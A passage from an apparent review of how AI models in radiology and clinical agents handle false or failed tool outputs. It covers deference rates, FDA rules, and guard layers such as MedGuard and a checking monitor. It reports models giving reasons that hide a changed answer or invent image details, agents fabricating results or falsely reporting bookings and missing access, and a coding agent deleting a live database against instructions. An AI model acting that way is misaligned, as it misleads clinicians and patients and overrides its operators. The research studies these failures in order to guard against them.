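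In one of Yang and colleagues' most dramatic results, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents from a sub-agent's report, and the override rate was 91.9%. But the models could not open the documents, and without the report they got only 40% right on questions with four options, so many of the correct answers they gave up were probably guesses.

Following a tool's result is harder to defend when the model has good evidence against it, such as a sum it can check or a feature it can plainly see in the image. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with everyday pictures by telling a Qwen vision model that a detector had found no trace of an object that was in the picture. The model's average probability that the object was visible was 0.14, compared with 0.99 after a true report. A false "no nodule detected" could have the same effect on a general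 model reading a scan.

Real tool errors may mislead models less often than planted ones. Liu and colleagues also examined 309 calls in which a real perception tool appeared to be wrong and the model had been right just before the call. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 13.9%. This is a rough estimate, because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on about a third of the sampled calls. The rate may be lower than for planted errors because real errors often concern details that don't affect the answer, whereas experimenters plant errors where they will matter.

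### A false finding on a radiology image

Roy and colleagues tested four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a public set of questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone, with a confidence rating and a one-sentence reason. It could then call an image-analysis tool and answer again. The tool was a stand-in that returned the opposite of the correct finding. In a separate condition, a message replaced the tool and quoted the same false finding as a radiologist's opinion.

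The table shows the commission errors among the cases that each model first answered correctly.

| Model | Correct from the image alone | Commission errors, false tool result | Commission errors, false claim from "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
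| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |

The models' resistance to the tool rose steeply from Haiku to Opus. Better image reading doesn't explain this, since Haiku was the most accurate from the image alone, though only by a few questions. The models were no more careful when the false result missed a real abnormality, which is the more dangerous error for a patient. Roy and colleagues report each model separately because Povyakalo's reanalysis of the mammography trial had shown that a tool can worsen some readers' performance without the average showing it.

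Claude Sonnet 5's 20% failure rate understates how often it failed when it received the false finding. It called the tool in only 8 of the 15 cases, and the pilot counted the other 7 as successes even though the model never saw the false finding. In the 8 cases where it called the tool, its failure rate was 37.5%.

The results for the "radiologist" are harder to interpret because the radiologist's finding arrived automatically, as ordinary prose in the user's message, while the tool's finding arrived as structured data, and only if the model requested it. The models may have been deferring to a human expert, to the user or to anything written in prose. Roy and colleagues propose two further conditions that would separate these explanations. One would put a machine's finding in the user's message, and the other would have the model fetch a radiologist's opinion through a tool.

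Yang and colleagues' results suggest that whether models accept false content more often from a tool than from a user depends on the task. They gave six models the same false content through a tool, from the user or as background text. In search tasks, the models accepted it at similar rates from the tool (75.4%) and from the user (77.4%). In arithmetic tasks, they accepted it 40.2% of the time from the tool but only 1.8% from the user. The models had no code executor when the content came from the user, so they may have done the sum themselves.

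The pilot is also very small, since Roy and colleagues stopped at 20 of the 251 questions they had planned to use. All four models came from one company and ran with different reasoning settings. The difference between the tool and the radiologist is statistically significant for the two strongest models, but the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

Deferring to a radiologist is also often sensible, because real radiologists are usually right. A better test is whether a model can reject a human error when the record contains evidence against it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* describes such a test of six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The models wrote radiology documents from simulated records, and in nearly half of the scenarios an outside document contained a misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body. Across all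 scenarios, the models recorded at least one seriously wrong or unsupported statement in 19.4% of runs. When a misleading document was present, they opened it in 83% of runs, whether or not they made an error. The problem was therefore how they judged the information, so searching more thoroughly would not have fixed it.

### Reasons that hide the change

Roy and colleagues used a language model to label the reason given with each second answer. The reasons given for commission errors almost never mentioned a disagreement. Eleven combinations of model and condition had commission errors. In ten of them, no reasons were labeled as mentioning a disagreement, and in the other, two out of 13 were. In each combination, between 67% and 100% of the reasons cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. Haiku did not mention the tool in 40% of the reasons it gave after adopting the tool's false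 result.

Some of the reasons also contained invented visual details. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered that the lungs were not overinflated, writing that both halves of the diaphragm "retain a normal upward dome/convex contour". After the radiologist's false claim, it described "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" in the same image and said this agreed with the radiologist.

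No person checked the labels, and the models' reasons were short, which left little room to discuss a conflict. But the diaphragm example is a clear case of fabrication regardless of the labels.

The invented description would look to an auditor like independent support for the radiologist's claim. Only the model's first answer shows that anything went wrong, which strengthens the case for logging the model's own reading before it receives a tool's result.

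The reasoning a model generates before its answer can be more informative than the answer itself. In the code test, Yang and colleagues examined runs where two Qwen reasoning models had adopted a false result. The reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88% of these runs for one model and 96% for the other, and it contained the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. The models rarely passed the doubt on to the user. Across all 14 models tested, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false search or code result included a warning, and excluding Muse-Glimmer-30B lowers the figure to 1.5%.

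A hospital could have software search the reasoning for such conflicts, but this would not work with every model. The GPT and Gemini models returned only summaries of their reasoning, and often not even that. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Yang and colleagues had readable summaries for 43 of the 519 runs in which it adopted a false search result. Such software might also raise many false alarms. Yang and colleagues looked for conflicts only in runs where the model had adopted a false result, so it is unknown how often the same models express doubt about correct ones.

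### Ignoring a correct result

A model can resist false results by ignoring the tool. Roy and colleagues also ran the pilot with a tool that returned the correct finding. In 4 of 20 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong. Claude Opus 5 did so in 16 of 18.

This means that a tool that was never wrong helped Opus answer at most one more question correctly than it did from the image alone. Opus answered 12 of the 18 questions correctly when the tool was wrong, and at most two more when the tool was right, for a total of at most 14. From the image alone, it answered 13 correctly.

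Haiku had the opposite problem. It got 3 of 20 right with the false tool, and by the same reasoning it could have got at most 19 right with the correct one. At these rates and an unaided accuracy of 90%, the break-even formula given earlier implies that a tool would have to be at least 94% accurate to be worth calling. The sample is tiny, but it shows why the commission-error rate needs to appear next to the accuracy with correct results, since Opus looks excellent on commission errors but poor on accuracy with correct results.

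Some benchmarks count adopting a tool's result as a success, whereas Yang and colleagues count it as a failure when the result is false. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models tools whose results contradicted what the models had probably memorised, and scored the tool's value as correct. A model that copied every tool result would therefore do very well on this benchmark but very badly on Yang and colleagues' test. On tasks that needed a tool, 17 of the models called it and then ignored the result less than 6% of the time. Failing to call the tool at all was much more common, at 12–29%. GPT-5.4-mini ignored about 5% of results in *ToolFailBench*, and it adopted 72% of the false search results in Yang and colleagues' test.

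Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that a model almost always copied the answers of a real, imperfect tool. Qwen2.5-7B had to identify the subjects of research papers using a neural network trained on the citations between them. It gave the same answer as the network at least 97.6% of the time. It could also request a score meant to flag papers the network was likely to get wrong, but in 83% of cases it made only one tool call before answering.

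Copying the network's output was a reasonable policy here, because the network was much more accurate than the model alone. But the general model added nothing to that output. A developer who reported only the accuracy of the whole system could easily credit the model with reasoning it had not done.

### Do stronger models resist false results?

In the pilot, Claude Opus 5 gave up one correct answer in 13 after a false tool result, while the four strong models in the search test gave up at least a third. The 95% interval for Opus extends to about 36%, so chance could account for much of this gap. Claude Sonnet 5, the only model in both studies, had similar rates in each, at 33.3% on search and 37.5% in the pilot cases where the false result reached it.

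If the gap is real, the designs of the two studies suggest several untested explanations. The pilot's models gave an answer before receiving the tool's result, which may have made them less likely to change it. They could also check the result against the image, whereas a model answering a factual question has only its memory to compare with several search results that agree with each other. Opus may also have generally ignored the tool rather than detected its errors, which would fit its near-identical answers with the correct and false tools.

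The wider evidence on model size is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that larger models usually adopted fewer false results, but not with every tool. Wang and Vemuri found that agreement with the tool rose from 60% to 98% as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest of those models often failed to copy the tool's output correctly, and all of them are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the best models.

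### Worse than having no tool

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model with the same instructions and varied only whether the tool returned correct information, misleading information or nothing useful. Most tests leave out this comparison.

| Model and task | Correct results | Nothing useful | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing several searches | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
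| GPT-4o, the same kind of questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths problems with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The search scores measure how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer, and the maths scores are the percentage of problems answered correctly. In all three tests, the model did far worse with a misleading tool than with a useless one.

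By the break-even formula, if the results for each question are either all correct or all misleading, Qwen2.5-7B needs correct results for about 44% of the search questions to do better than it would with no information. GPT-4o needs them for about 79%. A better general model needs a more reliable tool because it already answers more questions correctly without one, and misleading results can make it get those questions wrong.

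These models are old, and the search tool kept returning misleading results. GPT-4o used nearly all of its eight permitted steps on average, so some of its failures may have come from running out of steps rather than from relying on false results. When only the first search was misleading and the later ones worked, Qwen2.5-7B's score recovered to 39.1. A deterministic imaging tool would make recovery less likely, because calling it again repeats the error.

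### Prompts, labels and training

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried three separate instructions on six models: to compare the tool's result with the model's own knowledge, to check a suspicious result by a different method, and to report any conflict to the user. Each cell in the table below gives the adoption rate for false results, followed by the accuracy when the tool's results were correct.

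| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100% |
| Check | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

Yang and colleagues recommend the instruction to check because it reduced adoption without lowering accuracy. That is reasonable advice, but the models still adopted most of the false search results. The instruction to compare lowered accuracy for search, but nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%.

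In the pilot, telling the models to verify the tool's findings against the image cut Haiku's commission errors from 83.3% to 50.0% and Sonnet 5's from 20.0% to zero, though neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models' stated reasons still never mentioned a conflict, but they now cited the image every time, which a reviewer might take as proof that the model had checked it.

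Reliability labels did little to reduce adoption of false results. When Yang and colleagues labeled every false search result as having low reliability and told the models to take this into account, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a numerical reliability of 0.10, adoption was 71.5%, hardly different from 73.7% with a reliability of 0.95. The labels had no significant effect when the models weren't told to consider them. These results weaken the case that a tool can prevent overreliance by including its confidence or miss rate in its output. This might work better for medical tools if the general model were trained to use such figures, but that would need its own test.

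Training models to resist false results has had mixed success so far. Yang and colleagues' most consistent method used 327 pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same false search result, and trained models to prefer the one that resisted it. At best, this lowered the rate at which a model adopted false results from 83.1% to 78.4%, and accuracy with correct results fell slightly. Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate successful answers raised its adoption rate by about 12 percentage points. Gan and colleagues had more success with their chest X-ray agent, but they measured accuracy on the tools' natural errors, not resistance to planted ones. Natural errors may also be easier to learn from, because the planted ones probably followed no pattern.

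Yang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three of the models. A simple classifier could tell from that activity alone, almost perfectly, whether a code result was true or false, even when the model had accepted it. Pushing the activity towards the pattern for false results, a method called steering, cut Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on those problems from 23% to 29%. A push four times as strong cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%.

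Other remedies work outside the general model. Zhang and colleagues had software repeat each search and discard the results if the two versions differed too much. In their simulation, this let through no false results, but Qwen2.5-7B gained at most six points and Llama-3.1-8B got worse. Rejecting a bad result helps only if the model's own knowledge is good, because the model has nothing else to use. The method also relies on errors varying between attempts, so it would not suit a deterministic tool.

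Liu and colleagues tried to prevent unhelpful calls. When their Qwen model could use the tools freely, 11.8% of its calls turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one. They trained a small classifier that used the text of the conversation so far to block calls that seemed unlikely to help. It reduced the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 and, when trained on similar questions, raised accuracy by 1.65 points. In the radiology document test, fixed rules and a second language model checked the work just before the model saved it. Together they cut the share of runs with a serious error from 19.4% to 13.2%, but about two thirds of the actions they blocked would have been harmless.

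## What agents do when a tool breaks

A tool can also fail before it delivers any finding. The connection to a segmentation service may time out, a search of the patient's records may return only its first page, or a server may send an old blood test or another patient's scan. If the agent is saving something, such as an order for a follow-up CT, the connection may drop before a confirmation arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the order went through.

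When a tool breaks, a good agent would try another way to get the information or report that it is unavailable. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often agents do so in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four models eight ordinary tools, such as a file reader, a database and a calculator, and 30 tasks that each took several tool calls. Software then broke one of the calls in one of nine ways. The table covers 2,100 runs with a fault.

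| Model | Correct answer | Reported the failure or gave no result | False or unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Kaynar and colleagues call the false or unsupported answers "fabrication". The term covers claims that no tool output supports, but also wrong answers calculated correctly from incomplete data. In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported a total of $32,000, without warning that the figure might be wrong. The correct total was $48,750.

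Some of the difference between models must come from general ability, since Llama-3.1-8B would probably fail many of these tasks even with working tools. But Claude Haiku gave false answers more than three times as often as DeepSeek, though it found the right answer nearly as often.

### Why half the data is worse than none

The type of fault affected the outcome more than the model did. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission to read a file. In 78.1% of the permission-denied runs, the agent reported the failure or gave no result. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because in more than a quarter of the partial-data runs, the tool's output was too short or simple for the software to cut.

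Kaynar and colleagues then kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the broken tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. They also got more answers right with the message (60.5%) than with the partial data (42.0%), presumably because the message prompted them to look elsewhere. This is good evidence that tools can cause false answers, depending on how they fail.

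Agents that gave false answers usually went wrong when they first received faulty data, rather than after several failed attempts. When the data were incomplete or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. They accepted the data and built their answers on them, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in only 7.0% of runs. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment that varied what the tool returned, because an error message both prompts retries and makes the failure obvious.

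Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper divide in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on retrieving a value, such as a patient's haemoglobin, from a tool that never returned a usable one. The model almost never gave a false answer when the tool reported an error, but it gave a false value or a false excuse about 19% of the time when the tool reported success and the value was missing, garbled or out of date. The rate reached 45.3% when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, though this count includes answers that simply repeat the unusable text, such as "The balance is [REDACTED]", which would mislead very few people.

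Cut-off data caused the most false answers in Kaynar and colleagues' test but almost the fewest in Sethi and colleagues' test. This is probably because the text in the Sethi test broke off before the requested value, which made the gap obvious, whereas half a sales table still adds up to a plausible total.

In the tests described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that labelling a search result as unreliable did little to stop models from adopting it. An error message may work better because it replaces the result, leaving the model nothing to adopt. For example, a tool that measures tumour volume could return an error when it receives only 180 of a scan's 300 slices, instead of the volume of the tumour in those 180. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning hidden failures into reported ones in this way, but they did not test it.

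The tool's developers can't always do this, because the software that connects a tool to an agent may also drop information. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific tools for calls that appear to succeed even though some information is missing and neither the agent nor the user is notified.

### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

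The simplest remedy is to tell agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Kaynar and colleagues found that this reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It didn't help when data was partial, since an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

Sethi and colleagues had more success when they required their model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. False answers and excuses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The built-in prompts of the nine agent frameworks they examined include no instructions for handling a failed tool, so adding this line would be an easy improvement. But every tool return in their benchmark was unusable, so the results can't show how often the line makes a model reject a usable one.

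Kaynar and colleagues also built a Monitor, in which a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, follows the run. Once an error message has appeared, the Monitor can send the agent advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code does most of the checking:

1. If the answer is a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned.
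2. For other answers, the code searches the tool outputs for the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the code requests a restatement.
4. Claude then judges only whether the answer addresses the original question.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. In an earlier version, Claude judged directly whether an answer was fabricated, and rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

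The Monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. Checking may not account for all of the improvement, because Claude Sonnet was stronger than any of the agents and its advice could have helped them with the task itself. The Monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs in which the agent took about 11 steps.

With partial data, the Monitor lowered false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in about two thirds of those runs, because there was no error message to trigger it. The final check couldn't help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. Signed receipts have the same limit. The search for values would also pass an answer with one real number and one invented number.

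### MedToolFault and MedGuard

Tool faults are harder to handle in hospital records because data about the wrong patient can look normal, and the agent may have to change the record as well as read it. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested both problems in a simulated records system. MedToolFault is the benchmark, and MedGuard is a layer of software between the agent and the records server. A run succeeds only if the answer is right, the record contains every required change and the agent has made no forbidden change, such as a duplicate order.

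| Fault | What goes wrong | What MedGuard does |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects a search term that the agent expects to work | Finds the current term in the server's public description and corrects the request |
| Temporary failure | The server returns an error once | Repeats the read, up to a limit |
| Stale or incomplete data | An old result arrives, or only part of the history | Reads the authoritative record and follows every page |
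| Wrong patient | The return contains another patient's results | Checks the patient reference and reads the right record again |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result contradicts the final one | Keeps only final, amended or corrected results |
| Unclear write | The connection times out while the agent is saving | Compares the record before and after |

A write with an unclear outcome is the hardest failure to handle, because the agent receives the same timeout message whether or not the server saved the order. Resending the order may create a duplicate, but not resending it may leave the patient without the test.

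MedGuard searches for equivalent orders before it sends a new one, and searches again if the request times out. If exactly one new equivalent order has appeared, MedGuard treats the order as saved and doesn't repeat it. If none has appeared, it sends the order once more. If there are several, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved. In 60 cases where the server had saved the order despite the timeout, one Qwen3 model paired with software that simply retried created 51 duplicates. The model alone created five, and with MedGuard it created none.

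Zhan and colleagues tested nine setups of small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. On tasks that a setup had solved with working tools, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with a fault. Counting only those tasks separates the damage done by the fault from the model's inability to do the task. MedGuard raised the success rate on the same tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. The study includes 127,861 evaluations, but the main test reuses 255 tasks from 88 groups of patients, so the evidence is narrower than a reader might assume from the total.

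Follow-up tests compared MedGuard with giving the model more help. These are success rates with faults:

| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 49.0% | 70.0% |
| Written checklist for verifying results | 51.2% | 59.9% | 69.4% |
| Verification evidence for the model to interpret | 56.7% | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| MedGuard | 71.8% | 79.4% | 92.2% |

Most of the improvement came when software acted on the evidence, and giving the model the same kind of evidence but leaving the decision to it helped much less. This is the main advantage of a fixed check at the handover, which rejects another patient's blood test even if the general model would have missed the wrong name.

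Models often don't notice when a tool breaks. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, agents copied diagnosis codes from visit headers into patients' records and could write "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure. When the experimenters swapped in a header from a different patient, GPT-4.1 wrote "UNKNOWN" in only 17.4% of runs. It never detected a one-digit change in the record number. Current models may do better, but ordinary software can easily compare two record numbers.

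The advantage over written instructions did not clearly appear for Llama-3.1-8B, or for any of the four models tested on 100 questions from a separate set of patient records.

### What MedGuard costs and misses

MedGuard makes extra calls to the server, but in the comparison above it reduced the amount of text the models processed by 18% to 37%, probably because they spent less effort on recovery. On the separate set of questions, three of the four models processed slightly more text with MedGuard. Zhan and colleagues did not measure the delay to the user.

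MedGuard's check on writes assumes that a saved order is visible immediately and that nobody else is placing the same one. Either assumption could easily fail in a busy hospital. When the experimenters temporarily hid saved orders, all four models failed in all 60 cases. MedGuard would have found no new order and sent a second one. When another user placed an equivalent order at the same time, GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 cases, up from 3 without MedGuard.

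Some of the measured gain also depended on which request the error hit. MedGuard makes a preliminary request before passing on the agent's own, and in the standard test the temporary error often hit that preliminary request instead. When the experimenters moved the error to the agent's request, GPT-OSS did 2.75 points worse with MedGuard than without it.

For some models, MedGuard increased the number of runs with a forbidden change to the record. Out of 202 runs that required an action, the count rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini, but fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B. The increases may have occurred because repairing the connection lets a weak model complete more of its wrong actions as well as its right ones.

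MedGuard could also cause failures. On one set of tasks, Qwen3.5's successes with faults fell from 481 to 297 out of 732, and its successes without faults fell from 125 to 69 out of 138. Zhan and colleagues found that MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a generic one, so the model lacked the information it needed to correct its request and kept sending the same invalid one. A guard should therefore pass on the reason for a failure as well as block the bad result.

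MedGuard checks the return against the request, so it can't help if the agent requests the wrong patient. It also can't stop the model from misreporting a correct return. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal directly with patients, some agents based on Claude models told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the tool had returned July 3. Weaker agents sometimes reported a booking or a prescription refill that had never happened.

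Only some of these checks would transfer to imaging. Software could confirm that a scan belongs to the right patient, comes from the right date and has all its slices. But MedGuard works largely by checking against an authoritative record, and no such record exists for the outline of a tumour that nobody has measured before.

### Failures between agents

Some paired systems, like the brain-scan system, divide the work among several general models, which adds handovers between models. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into 14 types, a classification called MAST. About 32% of the failures arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's input. Another 44% came from system design and 24% from poor checking of the result.

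One run can contain several failures, so the share of runs affected is higher. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) recounted the 1,642 published traces and found a failure between agents in 53.3% of them. Both figures are rough because more than a third of the traces come from a framework whose logs rarely show one agent handing over to another, and 30 come from a system with only one agent. They also mainly concern messages between general models, so they don't measure the share of errors that arise between a tool and a model.

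Later work suggests that a group's success depends more on correcting mistakes than on avoiding them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared debates between models that ended in wrong answers with debates that ended in right ones. Errors in using tools or evidence were about equally common in both, at 38% and 39%. Failures to correct an error appeared in 94% of the unsuccessful debates and 37% of the successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition, since a group that ends with the wrong answer has failed to correct it. Still, the similar rates of tool and evidence errors suggest that groups can often recover from a bad tool result.

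Agents seldom check one another's claims by going back to the source. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no case where an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. When its browser tool was off, one agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched the page with a typed command. Such a false report could spread through the group and discourage further attempts.

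### Incidents in deployed systems

Few public incidents clearly show a failed handover. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest catalogue of agent failures. Most of its 487 records concern attacks or security weaknesses. In 92 there was no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. But only 38 of the 92 involved a generative AI system that acted by itself, and most of the others involved other kinds of autonomous machines.

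The best-known case is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes. The agent did harm with a tool that apparently worked, which is a different problem from a tool returning faulty output. The registry has no information on tool access for any of its 487 records, so it can't be used to determine how often faulty output was the cause. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the counts can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

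Medical device reports are somewhat closer to the subject. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 safety events reported to the FDA over six years. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, but problems with how people used the device were more likely to harm patients. These reports are also a poor guide to how often problems occur, since *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found much of the information in the FDA's database missing, vague or misleading. No public report appears to describe a patient harmed because a general model mishandled an imaging tool's output, but with records this incomplete, such a case could easily have gone unreported.

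*One note in three* (2026) examined three deployed AI scribes, which turn the audio of a consultation into a medical note. It found about 49 distinct errors, across 34 consultations, in which a scribe invented part of the patient's identity. When the audio didn't reveal the patient's name or sex, the scribe supplied one and used it throughout the note. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the note described him as "a 32-year-old woman". None of the scribes had access to a patient record. Taking the name and sex from the record would remove the need to guess, but the software would then need a rule for cases where the record and the audio disagree.

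## What a tool's clearance covers when a general model uses it

Radiology practices can already buy software that turns the output of AI models into a draft report. In June 2026, the Chicago company HOPPR (2026) announced that one such product, Presto, was on sale. HOPPR says the practice chooses the AI models that extract findings from the scan, and Presto writes those findings into the radiologist's own report template. Presto works with any commercial, open-source or in-house vision-language model, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). Presto also pulls measurements from bone-density images, scanned documents and ultrasound worksheets.

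Similar products are at an earlier stage. Aidoc's First Read analyses a chest X-ray and drafts report text for a clinician to review and approve. Its new FDA breakthrough designation may speed up Aidoc's dealings with the agency during development (Iversen, 2026, *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough designation for AI radiology report drafting tool*), but it does not permit Aidoc to sell the product.

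Jacobian, another company, uses an agent to adapt a draft written by a vision-language model called ARIES. Imaging Technology News' *Jacobian Announces Update to Agentic AI Platform* (2026) calls the work with ARIES a "research-focused collaboration". When the radiologist adds a finding, the agent sends it to ARIES, which re-evaluates the scan and updates the draft. This could weaken ARIES as a check on the radiologist, because a model that receives a finding may simply agree with it, as CT-Chat often did in the hint experiment described earlier.

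### What the FDA clears

Most narrow imaging tools reach the US market through a 510(k) application, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance covers an intended use, which normally specifies the task, the type of scan, the patients and the user. The FDA has cleared more than 1,500 AI algorithms, most of them for medical imaging, according to Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026).

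Tools that look for the same disease can have different intended uses. Detection software (CADe) marks suspicious spots, while diagnostic software (CADx) assesses what a finding is or how severe it is. Triage software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans.

Suppose a triage tool for blood clots in the lung misses 10 of 100 patients who have one. When the tool is used as intended, those 10 scans keep their normal place in the queue and a radiologist still reads them. If a general model treats "not flagged" as "no clot" and writes that in the report, those 10 patients get a wrong diagnosis, even though the tool's accuracy hasn't changed.

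The FDA recently refused to treat these categories as interchangeable. Harrison.ai, the maker of the radiology model mentioned earlier, had asked for an exemption covering four types of radiology software. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes the proposal, which would have let companies that already held a clearance add new capabilities by doing studies after release instead of filing new applications. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reply that holding a clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes used to develop the cleared device. If a clearance is weak evidence about the same company's next product, it is even weaker evidence about another company's system that includes the cleared device.

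The studies behind a clearance also assume a particular reader. The labelling of the mammography software approved in 1998, for example, assumed a radiologist who still searched the images carefully. When a general model replaces the radiologist, the system's accuracy depends heavily on how often the model overrides the tool, which a study of radiologists can't measure.

### Products with several functions

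FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), still the agency's current nonbinding guidance, covers any product in which the FDA reviews at least one function but not all of them. The agency looks at the other functions only for their effect on the one under review, so "an approved or cleared device may include functionality that FDA has not assessed". The company determines whether there is such an effect, according to JD Supra.

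The FDA gives the example of a phone app that detects skin cancer. The agency does not evaluate the phone or its camera, but it does evaluate test results showing that the app works with images from that camera. A general model that picks a CT slice or places a box for a segmentation tool plays a similar role to the camera, because it supplies the tool's input. The FDA lists this kind of dependency as a warning sign, so a manufacturer should include it in the hazard analysis.

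The guidance is less helpful about errors made after the tool has run. If a segmentation tool correctly measures a tumour and the general model attaches the measurement to the wrong date, the tool has still worked as specified. The FDA tells manufacturers to consider shared screens and how to ensure users act appropriately, but most of its questions are about whether the reviewed function still works.

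The FDA also recommends separating the functions as far as possible, for example by keeping their code and data apart. Separation makes the tool easier to review and stops a fault elsewhere from corrupting its calculation, but a general model can still misread the result.

If the manufacturer later changes an unreviewed function, it must assess whether the change could significantly affect the reviewed one. This assessment works best when one company controls the whole product. A practice that buys a tool from one company and a general model from another may be using a combination that neither company has analysed.

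### When drafting a report counts as a medical device

A general model that drafts reports may need its own review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains which decision-support software is regulated as a device. Under a 2016 law, such software is exempt only if it meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or similar signals, it works with medical information, it supports a health professional's decision without directing it, and it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

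Applied to general models in radiology, the guidance gives roughly these results:

| What the software does | Treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests one diagnosis, for a professional to review | No enforcement, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| Analyses the image itself to produce findings or measurements | Regulated as a device |
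| Uses a summary of what legally marketed detection software marked | The summary counts as medical information, but the other conditions still apply |
| Uses a radiologist's report to direct urgent stroke treatment | Regulated as a device |
| Gives recommendations directly to patients | Meets the definition of a device |

The policy in the first row is new. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA would have regulated such software, according to Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, whom Carey quotes in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. Lotter thinks the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases", but warns that a professional might not catch a wrong recommendation.

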